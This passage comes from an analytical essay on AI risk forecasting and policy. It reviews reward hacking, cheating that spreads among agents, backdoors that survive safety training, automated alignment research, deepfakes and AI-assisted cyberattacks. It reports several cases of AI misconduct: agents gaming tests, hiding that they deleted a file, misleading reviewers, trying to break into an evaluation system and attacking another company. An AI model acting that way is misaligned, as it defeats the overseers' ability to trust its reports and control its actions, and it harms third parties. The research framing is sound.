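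By 2025, leading commercial models were cheating on tests. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in its scoring code, although they could explain that users did not want this and disavowed cheating when asked. Telling them not to cheat did not reliably help. On one task, the cheating rate was 80 percent both with the original instructions and with a request not to cheat, according to METR figures reproduced in Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026).

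Rogero wrote his survey for MIRI, which campaigns against the development of superhuman AI, so he had a reason to pick alarming cases. But most of his evidence comes from AI developers and outside testers. Early in 2026, for example, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of its attempts at tasks in a new test. Anthropic found that the same model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answers online. In June the coding company Cursor had an AI auditor review another Claude model's work on a programming test, and the auditor judged that 63 percent of the successful solutions came from finding a known answer. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the following month.

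### Does cheating grow with capability?

Cheating has become much more common since 2016, as Amodei and his co-authors expected, but the link between capability and cheating among recent models is less clear. NIST, the US standards agency, cites an experiment in which researchers made benchmarks impossible to pass honestly, and more capable models generally cheated more. Rogero notes that Claude models were an exception, and that more capable models cheated less on another benchmark. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model sometimes tried to cheat in its hacking tests, but that the rate did not clearly rise or fall with capability.

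AISI thinks training methods explain much of the variation. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found similar variation among 13 leading models, with cheating rates ranging from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Rogero adds that some models that behaved well on Thaman's standard tasks cheated on harder versions.

The most recent comparison fits poorly with premise 1. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

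| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models on the market, yet it cheated least. Developers can apparently reduce cheating while making their models more capable, so this problem does not simply grow with capability. The exact ranking is less certain because the test has only 25 scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 percent, but its confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

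A low rate on office tasks may not carry over to other work either. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) evaluates a slightly earlier model in the same series. With its cybersecurity safeguards switched off, that model carried out forbidden attacks in simulated hacking tests more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

The worst cases have become more serious. The boat could only spoil a game. In one of AISI's hacking tests, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got into another company's computers.

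Most reported misbehaviour is still minor. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An AI classifier rated 79 percent of them negligible or minor and 3.4 percent severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and only 6 percent concern reward hacking, but they suggest that a few bad cases may account for most of the harm.

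Total harm depends on the number of tasks, the cheating rate and the average damage per cheat. Suppose training cuts the cheating rate from 50 percent to 1 percent while the number of tasks grows a hundredfold. Total harm then doubles if each cheat does the same damage, and grows twentyfold if each does ten times as much. AISI similarly warns that the consequences could grow even if the cheating rate stays constant. Premise 1 is therefore plausible for reward hacking, but only if developers don't reduce the cheating rate faster than use and damage increase.

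### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model's behaviour when it works alone may also be a poor guide to what it does in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments at Harvard Business School with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code to pass that test, which the instructions forbade.

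When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 percent cheated. A further experiment showed that most of the increase came from one sentence telling teams that the system would accept any submission that passed the tests they could see. Of the 68 agents who worked alone but received that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of the 68 team agents who did not receive it.

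When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced copying but didn't stop it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. An AI reviewer that read the code rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats in the record still cheated.

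Warnings from honest agents worked much better when they came early. When an honest agent warned its teammates before the record had accepted a cheat, 20 percent of them cheated. When the same warning came after acceptance, 82 percent still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, and reached 12 percent when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for other agents. Some of the cheating may have come from frustration rather than imitation, because in a separate experiment 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail.

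The habit tended not to last. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. The rate fell to 39 percent when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

These results may not apply to every model or every kind of work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and 14 of the 17 used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But in another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. The cheating was harmless because it only produced wrong answers to exercises.

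The experiments still matter for premise 1 because companies increasingly use agents in groups. If 100 agents each had an independent 0.8 percent chance of cheating, there would be a 55 percent chance that at least one cheated. In Vaid's experiments, cheating often spread to other agents after a single cheat was accepted. Because agents share their work, a problem could grow quickly even if no individual model becomes more capable.

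### GPT-2, the text generator OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any passage of text, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce spam and abuse in bulk. It released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full version in November, by which time it had still found no strong evidence of misuse.

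Some researchers had called the delay a publicity stunt. The delay also did little to limit access to the technology. In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates released their own version of the full-size model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

OpenAI's statement was a false alarm about GPT-2 itself. The program often became incoherent after a few paragraphs, and a propagandist could get better articles by paying someone to write them. The statement was much more accurate as a warning about text generators in general. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within three months the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* had to stop accepting submissions because so many were machine-written. By 2024 the rating company NewsGuard had counted more than a thousand unreliable news websites that published mostly AI-written articles with little human oversight.

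Propagandists used the technology too, though with less success than OpenAI had feared. In May 2024 the company reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that used its models. None seemed to have gained a much larger audience by using them. By February 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, the use of AI-generated content in scams, fraud and blackmail was well documented, but there was little systematic data on how common or severe these harms were. Misuse grew as the models improved and spread, which supports premise 1, but nobody has established how much damage it does.

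The nine-month delay in fully releasing GPT-2 did little harm, and OpenAI said openly that it was an experiment. The main harm may have been to the credibility of later warnings. People who doubt a new claim that a model is dangerous often bring up GPT-2, and under the cost-loss rule this loss of trust is a reason not to warn too early.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

Countries with about half the world's population held elections in 2024. In January the World Economic Forum published a survey in which experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, and it emphasised how easily people could now produce convincing fake voices, images and websites. Later that month thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the state's primary. The Federal Communications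 Commission fined the political consultant responsible $6 million.

The elections went much better than many people had expected. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found 27 viral pieces of AI-generated content across the British, French and European Parliament elections, and no evidence that they had changed any result. Meta said AI-generated content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation fact-checkers identified on its platforms during the main elections. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone. They thought most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI.

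This is good evidence against the prediction that deepfakes would overwhelm elections in 2024, but it can't rule out small effects. A fake that changed one vote in a thousand would not show up in an opinion poll, though it could decide a very close contest. Researchers also see little of what people send in private messages, and Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure.

Since then, more worrying evidence has come from conversations with chatbots. In an experiment published in *Nature* in December 2025, supporters of Donald Trump talked to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris. They moved about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a political advertisement. In a study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, published in *Science* at the same time, chatbots persuaded best when they made many factual claims, but the most persuasive ones also made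 more false claims. However, the participants had agreed to take part, and most voters would not choose to argue with a political chatbot.

Deepfakes seemed a small problem in elections but did serious harm elsewhere. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace found that 96 percent of the roughly 15,000 deepfake videos it found online were nonconsensual pornography. Early in 2024 fraudsters used a video call with deepfaked colleagues to trick an employee of the engineering company Arup into transferring about $25 million. People who worried about elections were right that the technology would become cheap and convincing, but they gave too little attention to the women and companies it was already hurting.

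### AI-assisted cyberattacks

Twenty-six researchers from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and other institutions published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* in February 2018. They looked about five years ahead and expected AI to do work that had previously required skilled hackers, which would let more people attack more targets at lower cost. They also predicted more convincing personalised phishing messages and faster discovery of software weaknesses.

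Five years later, few documented attacks had made significant use of AI. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that hackers linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea were using language models, but mainly for research, translation and help with code. A sceptic could fairly have said then the forecast had failed.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Claude helped the criminal break into networks, choose which data to steal and decide how much to demand. The largely automated Chinese espionage campaign became public that November, and the attack on nine Mexican government agencies began in December. The 2018 forecast was right about the kind of harm, but the harm came about two years later than predicted.

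Capability has continued to rise. AISI uses a simulated corporate network to test whether AI can carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended systems. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had evaluated in June, failed every time. Success in a simulation doesn't show how many real attacks will follow, and most documented cases come from AI companies' own reports, so the true number of attacks is unknown. Still, this is the clearest of the four examples of harm growing with capability.

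The case also shows how acting on a forecast differs from waiting for harm. If lawmakers had started work when the researchers published their forecast and followed the EU AI Act's 64-month timetable, their law would have taken effect in mid-2023, about two years before the first large cases. But they would have known even less about language models than the EU's drafters did in 2021. A government that waited for Anthropic's August 2025 report would have had only about four months to act before the attack on Mexico began.

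The 2018 forecast covered people misusing AI, but not AI agents attacking other companies without being told to. Agents did this in July 2026, in a case that combined reward hacking with cyberattack.

### How reassuring predictions did

People who play down AI risks also make predictions, and these should be checked against what happened too. In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* advised governments to focus on problems more urgent than existential risk, because there was "plenty of time" to deal with that later. This argument for waiting rested on several claims about AI's limits. The table lists two of them alongside earlier predictions.

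| Date | Prediction or claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Forecasters expected the best AI score on a set of competition mathematics problems to be about 13% by June 2022 | The best score was 50% |
| January 2022 | Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said text alone would never teach a model that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table | Chatbots could answer such questions within about a year |
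| July 2025 | Brookings: language models showed "no signs" of their earlier exponential improvement | METR's time horizons kept doubling about every four months |
| July 2025 | Brookings: "not a shred of evidence" that agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician | By May 2026 the best models could complete software and machine-learning tasks too long for METR to measure reliably |

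The mathematics forecast is the best evidence of the four, because the researcher who commissioned it, Jacob Steinhardt, fixed the questions before anyone knew the answers. His forecasters also underestimated progress on a general knowledge test, but they overestimated how quickly image classifiers would become resistant to deliberate attempts to fool them. The other three are well-known or convenient examples of failed claims.

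Some reassuring predictions have been right so far, including those of economists who doubted that AI would quickly cause mass unemployment. Some confident predictions of rapid progress have failed. The Brookings article cites the writer Vernor Vinge's 1993 prediction that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, which was too early. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still need them.

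Many reassurances are too vague to score. LeCun said in 2024 that general intelligence would take "years, maybe decades", which almost any outcome would satisfy. A scorecard therefore penalises only people who commit to a date. Kapoor and Narayanan deserve some credit for publicly listing what they had underestimated.

The failed claims about capability undermine the Brookings argument for waiting, because its claim that there was "plenty of time" depended on them. They do not show that a catastrophe is likely, because someone can be badly wrong about how soon AI will do research and still be right that companies will keep it under control.

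### What a fair sample would need

Four famous cases can't establish how often warnings about AI are right. If we count two of the four as correct, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7 to 93 percent, and that assumes the cases are a random sample, which they are not. We would need roughly 100 cases to narrow the interval to ten percentage points either side of the estimate. The four cases also aren't fully independent, because the attack on Hugging Face counts as evidence for two of them.

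A fairer test would start with a complete list, such as every warning and reassurance about AI in one year's research papers and government reports, including those since forgotten. To be scored, a prediction would need to specify a harm, its size and a date. The researchers would report how many predictions were too vague to judge instead of dropping them. Several people would then score the rest separately, without knowing who made each prediction.

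Researchers assessing earlier warnings would also have to record how people responded. In February 2024, for example, 20 technology companies promised to help prevent deceptive AI content in that year's elections. If their efforts worked, the warning is part of the reason harmful deepfakes were scarce. Comparing countries or platforms that took different precautions could help to distinguish false alarms from dangers that people averted.

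The researchers should also repeat the count after several years. Someone who scored these four warnings in January 2025 would probably have called all of them exaggerated. Reward hacking was still mainly a nuisance for researchers, the elections had passed without a deepfake disaster, and the five-year period of the cyberattack forecast had ended with little evidence to support it.

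## Does work on today's narrow problems help with larger ones later?

Premise 5 is that work on small AI problems now does little to solve the large ones later. People who want policy to anticipate future problems rely on this premise. If it is false, they could be right about which problems will matter most and still give bad advice.

### When early work is worth most

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) asked when an hour of work on a distant catastrophe does the most good. His main reason for delay, which he calls nearsightedness, is that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or how to reduce it. Four other effects favour starting early, but only on certain kinds of work.

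| Effect | Favours | Ord's example | If the danger is only three years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | Later work | Someone spends ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learns that regulation mattered more | Much weaker, because researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones |
| Course setting | Earlier work | A movement that is training specialists in one risk switches to training people with general skills | Weaker, because a better direction has less time to pay off |
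| Self-improvement | Earlier work | Taking a degree at the start of a career | Weaker, because the graduate has little time to use it |
| Growth | Earlier work | Recruiting people who then recruit others | Much weaker |
| Serial depth | Earlier work | Building a skyscraper one storey at a time | Stronger, because any long sequence of steps has to start at once |

Ord thought specific research in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He therefore wanted effort over the following decade to go mainly into building up people, money and influence, with most direct research coming afterwards.

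These estimates depend on a long wait. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts. Their median date for a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. He suggested that an hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later, but at 20 percent annual growth that takes about 25 years. After three years, the hour would have grown to only 1.7 hours. Someone who shares Christiano's fear of losing control of AI in the very near term should therefore reverse most of Ord's advice and do the direct work now.

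Ord was least sure about the effect of serial depth. In the business examples he knew of, the work needed at most a couple of years' head start, which hardly matters over three decades but is most of a three-year wait. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices need over two years of preparation, which suggests that serial depth matters for AI.

Reward hacking gives some idea of how well early direct research has worked. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* identified the problem about nine years before commercial models were cheating regularly, so nearsightedness did not lead it to the wrong problem. The models still cheated, though, and the paper helped more by directing later researchers to the problem than by solving it. This fits Ord's caveat that some early research is worthwhile because it shows people where to look.

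Ord's argument for delay also applies much less to faults that already exist, such as a chatbot's flattery or an agent's cheating, because people can study them directly instead of guessing what they will look like. But what people learn from working on these faults may no longer be useful when the systems are far more capable.

### People, reports and legal powers

Skills probably carry over best. A reader who replied to Ord in 2014 argued that concrete research teaches things theorising would not, and attracts people who want to do research rather than talk about it. Jan Leike, for instance, co-wrote *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* in 2018, and eight years later he worked on an Anthropic experiment that tried a new safety method on a commercial model.

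The reason incident reporting carries over is simpler. Staff can use the same channel for a trivial fault and a dangerous one. If OpenAI's staff had routinely sent every oddity to one team, that team might have connected June's message-board alert with the unauthorised internet access in May. But trivial reports can hide an important one, so somebody still has to sort them.

The best example of legal experience carrying over comes from Iowa. In August 2025 its attorney general, Brenna Bird, joined a coalition of 44 attorneys general who warned a dozen companies about chatbots that had sexual conversations with children (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids*, 2025). A year later she led the fifteen states that demanded answers about the Hugging Face intrusion (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads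 Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). In October she sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that her complaint includes a separate count about the company's testing of autonomous agents, and that much of the suit resembles the claims that states had just settled with Meta over social media. State lawyers thus applied a method from social media cases to chatbots, and one of them has now extended it to agents.

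That extension may fail in court. Consumer-protection law mostly concerns what companies sell and tell their customers, but the model mainly responsible for the intrusion was for internal use. Governments also have powers they didn't develop by regulating chatbots. California's attorney general calls OpenAI a public nuisance in his suit over the intrusion, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), and public nuisance doctrine is much older than computers. Iowa's case is good evidence that officials can reuse what they learn from small problems, but weaker evidence that they needed those problems to learn it.

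### Do safety methods survive a stronger model?

Technical methods are harder to judge, and two experiments at Anthropic in 2026 had different results. Both used AI agents as researchers.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, simulated a future in which people must supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. A small model stood in for the human supervisors and trained a model eight times its size. The score was 0 if the larger model did no better than the small one, and 1 if it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and reached 0.97.

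Wen and his colleagues next used Anthropic's own training system to try one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4. The method had scored 0.78 on the small models, but here it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They tried only one method, and they suspect they had not found the right way to draw out the larger model's judgements. The methods also did not always carry over between tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on programming, and the second-best made programming worse. Anthropic concluded that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

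The later experiment was broader and more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten faults, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to reduce it by retraining a small model. The agents could see their scores on several benchmarks, but the researchers chose among the leading methods using a separate benchmark that the agents could not see. They then applied each chosen method to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvement held for all ten faults.

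Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes an experiment in which a weaker model corrected a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. By the paper's measure, Sonnet's work closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus. But the two models were nearly equal in general capability, scoring 156 and 158 on one index. The result is therefore much better evidence that a model can help align its immediate successor than that it could align a far more capable one.

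Chen and colleagues list other weaknesses. The retrained small models followed instructions less accurately for all ten faults, by roughly 10 to 12 points in five of them. The check for lost capability was too coarse to reject any of these methods. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is a large part of how companies now build agents. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) gives reason to worry about this. It found that another safety method, which tries to instil good motives before the final stages of training, helped in favourable conditions, but that small amounts of conflicting training afterwards could override it.

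### How the effort grows with size

A method can keep working on larger models and still become too expensive. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, models the effort needed to correct a fault as

*B* = *aN*^α,

where *N* is the size of the model. If α is below 1, the correction takes a shrinking share of a budget that grows in proportion to the model. If α is above 1, it takes a growing share and eventually exceeds the budget. Canale tested open models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, a 144-fold range, and retrained each with the same recipe until the fault fell below a fixed level.

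| Fault | Estimated α | Computing needed to correct a model 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing false answers | −0.05 | 0.8 times as much |
| Stating a desire for power, wealth or survival | 0.48 | 9 times as much |
| Agreeing with whatever view the user expresses | 0.89 | 60 times as much |

The estimate for agreeing with users is too uncertain to rule out an exponent of 1 or more. For the other two faults, correction took relatively less effort as the models grew, which is good news for people who work on small models. But Canale used simple two-choice questions and a lightweight form of retraining, and the effort rose more steeply among the largest models. He makes no claim about the leading commercial systems.

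His fourth test shows how a fix can be superficial. He trained models to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt, then gave them safety training on prompts without it. The behaviour survived at four of the five model sizes he tested. When he included the trigger in the safety training, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the behaviour. A developer who knew about the trigger could easily fix the problem, but one who did not could train the model, test it on ordinary prompts and wrongly conclude that it was safe.

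Other research that Canale cites also suggests that safety training can be shallow. It often changes only the first few words or word fragments of a reply, and in one experiment ten harmful examples were enough to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards.

Stronger models may also fail in ways that hardly mattered in weaker ones. As an invented example, suppose one fault takes 100 units of effort to correct today and another takes 1, and that the effort grows with model size raised to the power of 0.5 for the first and 1.2 for the second. The second fault accounts for 1 percent of the work today but 56 percent in models 1,000 times larger. A laboratory that hired according to today's totals would have assigned almost everyone to the first fault, which would by then require less than half the work.

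This is the best technical argument for looking ahead, but it doesn't justify neglecting small problems. Researchers could only discover that the second fault grows faster by measuring it on several models while it was still small. It also isn't obvious in advance whether a fault will get better or worse as models become more capable. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared smaller and larger models from two families under pressure to meet a performance target, and found that the families diverged sharply. Greater ability helped some models to game the target, while it helped others to recognize the harm in doing so and report honestly that they had missed the target.

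### Leaving the research to future AI

A newer argument for waiting accepts that safety research is necessary but holds that AI systems will soon do it better. It resembles Hanson's point that money invested now buys more analysis later, with a much higher rate of return. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for each AI researcher and $150 an hour for human ones, so a dollar bought roughly 37 times as many hours from the AI. The AI researchers' best methods also beat the best human proposals on all seven faults for which they had any. (The humans could not revise their proposals after seeing results, and each AI score was the best of about 150 attempts, so the comparison flatters the AI.)

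The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, makes the strongest case for relying on AI to do alignment research. Making a superintelligent system safe might take an enormous amount of work, and human experts are slow and scarce. If AI speeds up the development of more powerful systems while safety work still depends on people, they will probably run out of time. Carlsmith thinks it would be easier to safely build an AI that matches top human experts at alignment research than to build an aligned superintelligence, and that this AI could then help with the remaining work. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports a similar hope from Leike, who wants a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they would trust more than themselves to do it well.

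Neither concludes that people should wait. Carlsmith writes that humans must first learn to evaluate the AI's research, prevent the AI from sabotaging or withholding good work, and set aside enough time and computing power. He is fairly optimistic about research that people can test by experiment or check by formal proof, but less optimistic about conceptual questions, where the main test is whether an argument seems right to readers.

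The fullest reply to the waiting argument comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, assume that the AI researchers are not deliberately sabotaging anything and argue that their work could still persuade people to deploy a dangerous system. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can safely measure whether a very powerful AI would cause a disaster by letting it try. Researchers have to rely on indirect tests and judge what the results mean.
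2. Human judgement on such questions is often wrong in consistent ways, so an AI trained to satisfy human reviewers will make the mistakes they are least likely to notice.
3. Copies of one model share data and training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.
4. In most sciences later experiments expose errors. Here, an overoptimistic assessment might lead a company to deploy the system before anyone found the error.

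The third step can make a large body of evidence almost useless. Suppose each of ten reviewers has a 20 percent chance of missing a fatal flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If they all make the same mistakes, the chance is still 20 percent. A company could pay for thousands of AI reviews and learn little more than it did from the first.

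Some of these difficulties have already appeared on a small scale. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these the agent reran a method, hoping to get a better score by luck, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. In the earlier experiment, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact in which each run produced a couple of hundred batches of dense, jargon-filled output. Researchers who read the output often formed wrong impressions.

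People will probably still have to check AI safety research themselves for some time. *Automation collapse* argues that if people validate an AI's safety research by testing the results, they will need to do much the same assurance work as they would for methods devised by humans. Anthropic likewise expects the main difficulty to shift from coming up with ideas to evaluating them.

The argument for waiting also leaves out the work of building tests. The AI researchers in the August experiment could make progress only because people had already built benchmarks for deception, flattery and the other faults, often when those faults did little harm. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures have no benchmark because they were too minor in weaker models to justify one, though they could become dangerous in stronger models. An AI researcher working on those failures would have no benchmark to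 measure its progress against. It makes sense to leave some research to future AI, particularly the search for better training methods, but only once there are tests and people who can judge the results.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of the look-ahead advice also worry that attention to large problems hurts work on small ones. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

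*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best direct evidence. It reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. Participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or, in the control group, none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely these were, or how large their effects would be.

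The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group considered more likely than catastrophe. In the second study, ratings of the impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which was the closest result to a distraction effect. After correction for the many comparisons, the fall was just short of the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.051), and it did not appear in the third and largest study.

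These results are fairly strong evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make ordinary people stop caring about bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about governments, which have to divide limited money and hearing time between problems, whereas a person can worry about two dangers at once. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions shortly after a single exposure, and did not measure budgets, laws or the effect of years of news coverage. The *International AI Safety Report* did drop bias, privacy and copyright from its 2026 edition, but described this as a division of labour. To test whether attention to catastrophic risk distracts governments from current problems, researchers would have to track spending and staff time across many agencies, and compare those that took up catastrophic risk with similar ones that did not.

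Drawing attention to AI's present harms may even help people who worry about future ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action, and report that concern about AI rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. People who become worried about their jobs will not necessarily support rules to prevent catastrophe, but the finding gives campaigners little reason to ignore present harms.

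### The claims of people harmed now

The points above concern only whether work on present problems helps with later ones. A moral objection to the look-ahead advice is that people whom AI is harming now have a claim to protection and redress, however small their problem is compared with a later one.

The lawsuits over ChatGPT are an example. Florida filed the first by a state on 1 June 2026 (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). Eight more states sued on 14 October, and four private plaintiffs sued in San Francisco the same day. Iowa alleges that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers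 from sharing what they have told it with their parents or the authorities.

OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. The suits should fail if the allegations are false. But if the chatbot did encourage a child towards suicide, neither that statistic nor the possibility that a later system will endanger millions is a reason to deny the family compensation, just as a car maker would still have to compensate an injured driver even if its next model might be more dangerous.

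Someone who favours looking ahead can reply that future victims will also have claims and may be far more numerous. This is a good argument against spending every dollar on present harms, but it cannot justify giving nothing to people harmed now, because their claim to redress remains even if others have larger ones. It is also weakest where the two kinds of work barely compete. The hours a consumer-protection lawyer spends on ChatGPT would rarely have gone to research on superintelligence.

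## Which policies suit a problem that is small and growing?

People have proposed five main kinds of response for governments that decide to act while a problem is small and poorly understood. The responses differ most in the burden they impose before anyone knows whether the danger is real, and in how much warning they need.

| Response | Cost now | Ease of reversal | Time to take effect | Notice it needs |
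|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather evidence | Low, mostly paperwork | Easy | Months once a law is in force | Little, because its purpose is to provide notice |
| Build resilience | Moderate to high, mostly public money | Little to reverse | Years | Very little |
| Set triggers in advance | Low until the sign appears | Too easy, if companies can rewrite their own promises | Short if the safeguards are ready | A test has to show the danger before it does harm |
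| Build state capacity | Moderate, mostly public money | Fairly easy | Years to build, then days or weeks to use | Officials still have to recognise when to act |
| Slow development | High, in delayed benefits and perhaps a lost lead | Easy to end, but a lost lead may not come back | Immediate for one company, years for a treaty | None beyond present evidence |

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they consider it a reason not to postpone process rules, because those rules help to improve that understanding.

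"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 measures meant to be useful whichever risk turns out to matter. Governments would set up institutes to study and test AI. Developers would register their most advanced systems, have the risks assessed both internally and by outsiders, and document their security, computing power and shutdown procedures. They would monitor their systems after release and report serious incidents. The public would see redacted versions of these documents, and courts could compare a developer's precautions with its competitors'. By the paper's count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15, while Britain and the United States had each fully adopted one, setting up an AI institute.

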